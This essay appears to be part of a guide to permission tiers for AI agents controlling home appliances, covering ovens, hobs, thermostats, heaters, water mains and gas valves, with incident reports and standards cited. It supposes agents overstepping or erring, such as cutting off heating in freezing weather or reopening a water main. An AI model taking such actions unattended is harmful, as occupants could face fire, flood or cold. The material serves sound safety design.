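Manufacturers also differ on whether an oven should contain food when it is set for remote start. LG forbids food in the oven before or during Remote Start, which heats for at most an hour. In a different Thermador manual, the first step in *To set remote start* is to put the food in. Home Assistant's *Home Connect* page lists a sensor that shows whether an appliance will accept a remote start. A permission engine can check that sensor, but it can't tell from it whether the oven is empty, contains food or has something else inside, such as a chopping board.

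On the Thermador oven with the "permanent" option, starting to cook by hand activates remote start without anyone deliberately pressing the remote start button. The app can then change the settings or start something new.

A permission engine should require the button press and still ask for approval of the agent's request, because the person who pressed the button didn't agree to a particular temperature or time. It could reasonably skip the question if the press was within the past hour, opening the door would have cancelled it, and an awake adult is home.

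The US safety standard for electric ranges, UL 858, accepts a weaker protection. According to a summary of changes to the standard by the testing company Intertek, smart ranges that can still be operated remotely after somebody opens the door need a written warning not to store anything flammable in, on or near them. The Thermador manual prints that warning, but it only helps if everyone who puts trays away has read it.

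### Ovens and hobs that came on by mistake

In 2019, some owners of June countertop ovens found them preheating by themselves. One had roasted potatoes at about 5 p.m. and left them inside to cool. The oven came on at 1:20 a.m. and baked them at 425 °F (about 220 °C) for more than four and a half hours, according to Techdirt's *Rogue 'Smart' Ovens Again Highlight How Dumb Tech Is Often The Smarter*. June blamed its Alexa integration for one accidental start and suggested that a user had caused another by tapping something in the app, according to Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize*. These few reports aren't enough to tell how common the problem was.

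A remote-start button might not have prevented the potato incident. If cooking by hand activates remote start and nobody opens the door afterwards, a 24-hour limit would still allow a start at 1:20 a.m.

The Spoon's *June to Release Software Update to Prevent Accidental Oven Preheating* describes two planned fixes. Owners would be able to disable remote preheating, although it would remain enabled by default. Later, the oven would use its camera and door sensor to detect when it was empty, then turn off the heat after a set time. That safeguard might well not have stopped the potatoes from burning, because the oven wasn't empty.

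Hobs are worse because people leave things on top of them. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024) covers about 1.1 million ranges whose front knobs people and pets could turn by accident. Samsung had received over 300 reports of this since 2013, and the ranges had been involved in about 250 fires. People are more likely to report an accidental start that causes a fire, so the true share that do is surely lower than five in six. These ranges were turned on by their knobs, but a hob turned on by remote command gets just as hot.

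"Hob on" therefore belongs in the barred tier. A possible exception is closed-loop induction cooking, where a sensor's feedback controls the heat. According to a later Intertek summary, UL 858 permits remote operation of this kind if the user has enabled it at the appliance. The user can then start it repeatedly, so the one-time setting does not show what is on the hob at each start.

### Does Google still exclude ovens?

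In the January 2026 changelog reproduced by Droid Life (2026), the note excluding smart ovens applies only to the action that starts, stops and pauses appliances. The separate action for turning a "specific device" on or off has no such note, and it is unclear from the changelog whether that action works on ovens.

Google was expanding its appliance controls again in May, so the January wording isn't good evidence of what automations can do now. An owner can check whether the automation editor lists the oven among its available actions. If it does, the manufacturer's button may be the only physical safeguard left, and Thermador's "permanent" setting removes it.

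Google's certification rule for cooking appliances dates from 2021, according to 9to5Google's *Google adding quality, performance guidelines for smart home devices*. The rule is a reason to rate a certified oven as less risky than an uncertified one, but it doesn't justify letting an agent start either one unattended.

### A thermostat with limits

A central thermostat controls a boiler or heat pump that normally has its own safety cut-outs, so a wrong setting is unlikely to start a fire. The harm comes from a house that is too hot or too cold, and a temperature limit can prevent most of it.

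Suppose 1 in 100 of the agent's temperature changes is wrong, a person would catch 80% of those, and asking costs 20p as in the earlier table. Without limits, the agent might set 5 °C in January or 30 °C in July, so assume a wrong change does £50 of harm on average. Asking then prevents 40p of expected harm per command, twice its cost, so the command should be confirm-first.

Now suppose the thermostat accepts only settings between 18 and 22 °C. The average harm might fall to £2, mostly from discomfort and wasted fuel. Asking would prevent less than 2p of harm, so the command should be allowed. These amounts are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as the average harm stays below £25.

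This helps explain why *Home Control Policy Layers* requires confirmation for climate devices while *Childproofing the Control Plane* allows heating changes on listed devices. Either policy can be right, depending on how far the agent can change the temperature.

The limit also catches unit errors. An agent that sends "20" to a thermostat set to Fahrenheit requests about −7 °C. The thermostat or the permission engine has to enforce the limit, since an agent might not follow one that exists only in its instructions.

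The lower temperature limit should suit the person in the home who copes worst with cold. If the thermostat is in the hall, 18 °C there could mean 14 °C in a grandmother's bedroom, so her room needs its own sensor. If nobody can measure the temperature where she sleeps, turning the heating down should still require confirmation.

### When "off" is the dangerous command

A permitted temperature range may not prevent an agent from turning the heating off, because many thermostats treat "off" as a separate mode. An agent told to save money could keep to the 18 °C minimum while the family is home, then turn the heating off when they go away in January. A pipe could then freeze and burst, causing a leak that the agent would have to stop.

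Air conditioning poses the same problem in very hot weather. Turning it off saves electricity when the house is empty, but could kill the grandmother if she is asleep there during a heatwave, and she may not notice the danger in time.

"Heating off" and "air conditioning off" can be allowed in mild weather. They should be confirm-first when the forecast is freezing or very hot, or when the agent has no reliable weather data. If nobody answers the request, the system stays on and uses some fuel. When the house is empty in winter, it is better to allow the agent to lower the thermostat to a temperature that protects the pipes.

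Plugs need similar care, since one could be powering a refrigerator or medical equipment. Rahmati and colleagues put turning a switch off in the same risk group as turning it on. The agent should be allowed to switch off a plug only when someone has recorded that whatever it powers can safely lose power.

### Portable heaters

A temperature limit can't make the fan heater in the grandmother's room safe, because a smart plug can only turn the power on or off. The US Fire Administration advises people to turn space heaters off when they leave the room or go to bed. An agent that turns the heater on while she is asleep or while nobody is in the room goes against that advice.

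The surroundings matter at least as much as the heater. North Carolina's Office of State Fire Marshal attributes 54% of home heating fire deaths to equipment too close to things that can burn, such as furniture, clothing or bedding. A blanket can slip off the bed, and neither the plug nor an adult at work would detect it.

A smart plug can start a heater only if somebody has left the heater's own switch on. Leaving the switch on is a little like pressing an oven's remote-start button, except that it doesn't expire and isn't tied to a door. The heater may also come back on after a power cut if the plug returns to its previous setting.

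"Portable heater on" therefore belongs in the barred tier. Anyone in the room can normally use the switch on the heater, so the ban causes little inconvenience. The action could move to confirm-first for somebody who can't reach the switch, if that person, or a carer in the room, approves each request and can see what is near the heater. The plug should then cut the power after a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes. Automatic shut-off for tipping or overheating makes this exception safer, but it doesn't justify starting the heater when nobody can see it.

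The agent should be allowed to turn a portable heater off unattended, even on a cold night. If the heater is the grandmother's only source of heat, the agent should also warn somebody that her room is getting colder. Cold can harm her over several hours, while a fire can do so in minutes, so there is more time to correct a mistaken shutoff.

### Water heaters

A water heater differs from the other two devices, although a platform may show all three under "heating". The tank normally has its own thermostat and a valve that releases excess pressure, so switching it on at a usual time is a good candidate for the allowed tier.

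Changing the water temperature is riskier in both directions. Very hot water can scald a child or an older person within seconds. If the water is only warm, Legionella bacteria can grow in the tank and cause severe pneumonia. The agent should be free to choose a temperature only within a narrow range set by the installer. Changes outside that range should be barred even with approval, because an ordinary approver is unlikely to know the safe limits.

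The agent may switch the hot-water tank off for an afternoon. If the tank has been off during a two-week holiday, the agent should heat it fully before anyone showers. It should leave an electric tank off while the water main is closed, unless somebody has confirmed that the tank is full, because an electric element can burn out if it isn't surrounded by water.

### Closing and opening the water main

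The case for acting without approval is stronger for closing the water main during a leak than for any other command here. In the simulated house that ElMallah and colleagues built, a burst hose spilled 60 litres in 90 seconds. At that rate, a leak that starts at 3 a.m. and runs until somebody reads the approval request at 7 a.m. would release 9,600 litres.

The agent should close the valve first and then ask whether to keep it closed. Asking first and closing the valve after a minute without an answer would be much better than waiting all night, but it would still add 40 litres. If the alarm was false, closing the valve causes a minor inconvenience, such as a cold rinse or a delayed cup of tea.

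The agent should close the valve that stops the leak while cutting off as little of the house's water supply as possible, such as the one that feeds the washing machine. It also has to check that the flow has stopped, because a valve can stick, and some older British houses have a loft tank that keeps feeding a leak after the main valve is closed.

Fire sprinklers are the main exception. Hall and McGree report that automatic extinguishing systems were present in 12% of reported home cooking fires, but those fires accounted for only 1% of the deaths. Part of that difference may come from the kinds of buildings that have these systems, but cutting off a sprinkler is still a serious mistake.

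It is also an easy one for an agent to make:

1. A fire starts in the kitchen and a sprinkler opens.
2. Water reaches the leak sensor on the floor.
3. The agent closes the main to stop the leak.
4. The sprinkler runs dry while the fire is still burning.

The best solution is to branch the sprinkler pipe off before the automatic valve, so that closing the valve doesn't affect the sprinklers. Otherwise, a fixed rule should keep the valve open while any smoke or heat alarm is sounding. If the valve can't receive those alarms, closing it should be confirm-first, even though waiting for confirmation risks a flood. Closing it should also be confirm-first if somebody uses home dialysis equipment that needs running water.

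Reopening the main is much harder to justify. A dry sensor doesn't mean the pipe has been repaired, because the floor would also dry if only the closed valve were stopping the leak. An agent that reopens the valve whenever the sensor is dry could flood the kitchen repeatedly.

Reopening the water main could also cause water damage if someone tried the bath tap while the water was off and left it open. "Open water main" should therefore be confirm-first, with approval from a person in the house who has checked the pipe and the taps. If there is a fire in a house where sprinklers share the closed supply, a fixed rule should instead reopen the valve at once, since water damage is the smaller risk.

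### Gas valves

If a gas alarm sounds, the agent should close the gas valve without asking, because the gas could explode before anyone answers. At other times, closing the valve should be confirm-first, since it may shut off the heating and hot water in winter, and restoring them can require a qualified engineer.

A gas leak also raises the risk rating of commands that are normally harmless. Ordinary electrical switches can make a spark, so people who smell gas should leave them alone. An agent that turns on the hall lamp to help people get out could ignite the gas. Once the alarm sounds, the agent should close a valve designed to shut off gas during a leak, tell people to leave and send no commands to lights, fans or plugs.

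An agent should not be allowed to reopen a gas valve unattended. When the gas supply stops, pilot lights and burners go out. If the supply returns while a hob knob is still open, unburned gas can flow into the kitchen. Modern appliances often have a device that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out, which lowers the risk, but an older hob may not.

Confirmation from a phone doesn't help here, because somebody has to be in the house to check every appliance and relight any that need it, and that person can open the gas valve by hand. Letting the agent open it gains very little even in a home where every appliance has flame protection, and that assumption would be wrong if someone had forgotten a camping stove or old gas fire without it.

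### Why these devices often have no rule of their own

Most of the permission schemes name locks and alarms but leave ovens and valves to a default. The default is "ask first" in mesa-core and refusal in *Childproofing the Control Plane*.

Part of the reason is probably who wrote the rules. Software developers and security researchers think about attackers, and a lock has an obvious attacker. Appliance manufacturers are held responsible for burns and fires, so they distinguish between ovens, hobs and coffee machines. They also know what the product is, whereas a home platform may label a heater only as a "switch", and "valve" could mean water or gas.

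Thermostats get their own rules more often, perhaps because so many people want an agent to control them. Users would quickly get annoyed if the agent had to ask before every half-degree change, but few people will notice a poor rule for the water main until a pipe bursts.

A default of "ask first" works quite well for preheating an oven but is too permissive for reopening a gas valve. Its worst effects are on protective commands, such as closing a main or turning off a forgotten oven. If nobody answers at 3 a.m., the main stays open and the oven stays on. A default of refusing every unlisted command has the same result at any hour.

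Owners can fix much of this without classifying every device. They can add four exceptions to their default that let the agent turn off the oven, turn off a portable heater, close the water main when a leak sensor is wet, and close the gas valve when the gas alarm sounds. An attacker could abuse these to spoil a meal or cut off the water, and that is a fair objection in a house with sprinklers or dialysis equipment. In most other homes, those harms are much smaller than a fire or flood while everyone is asleep.
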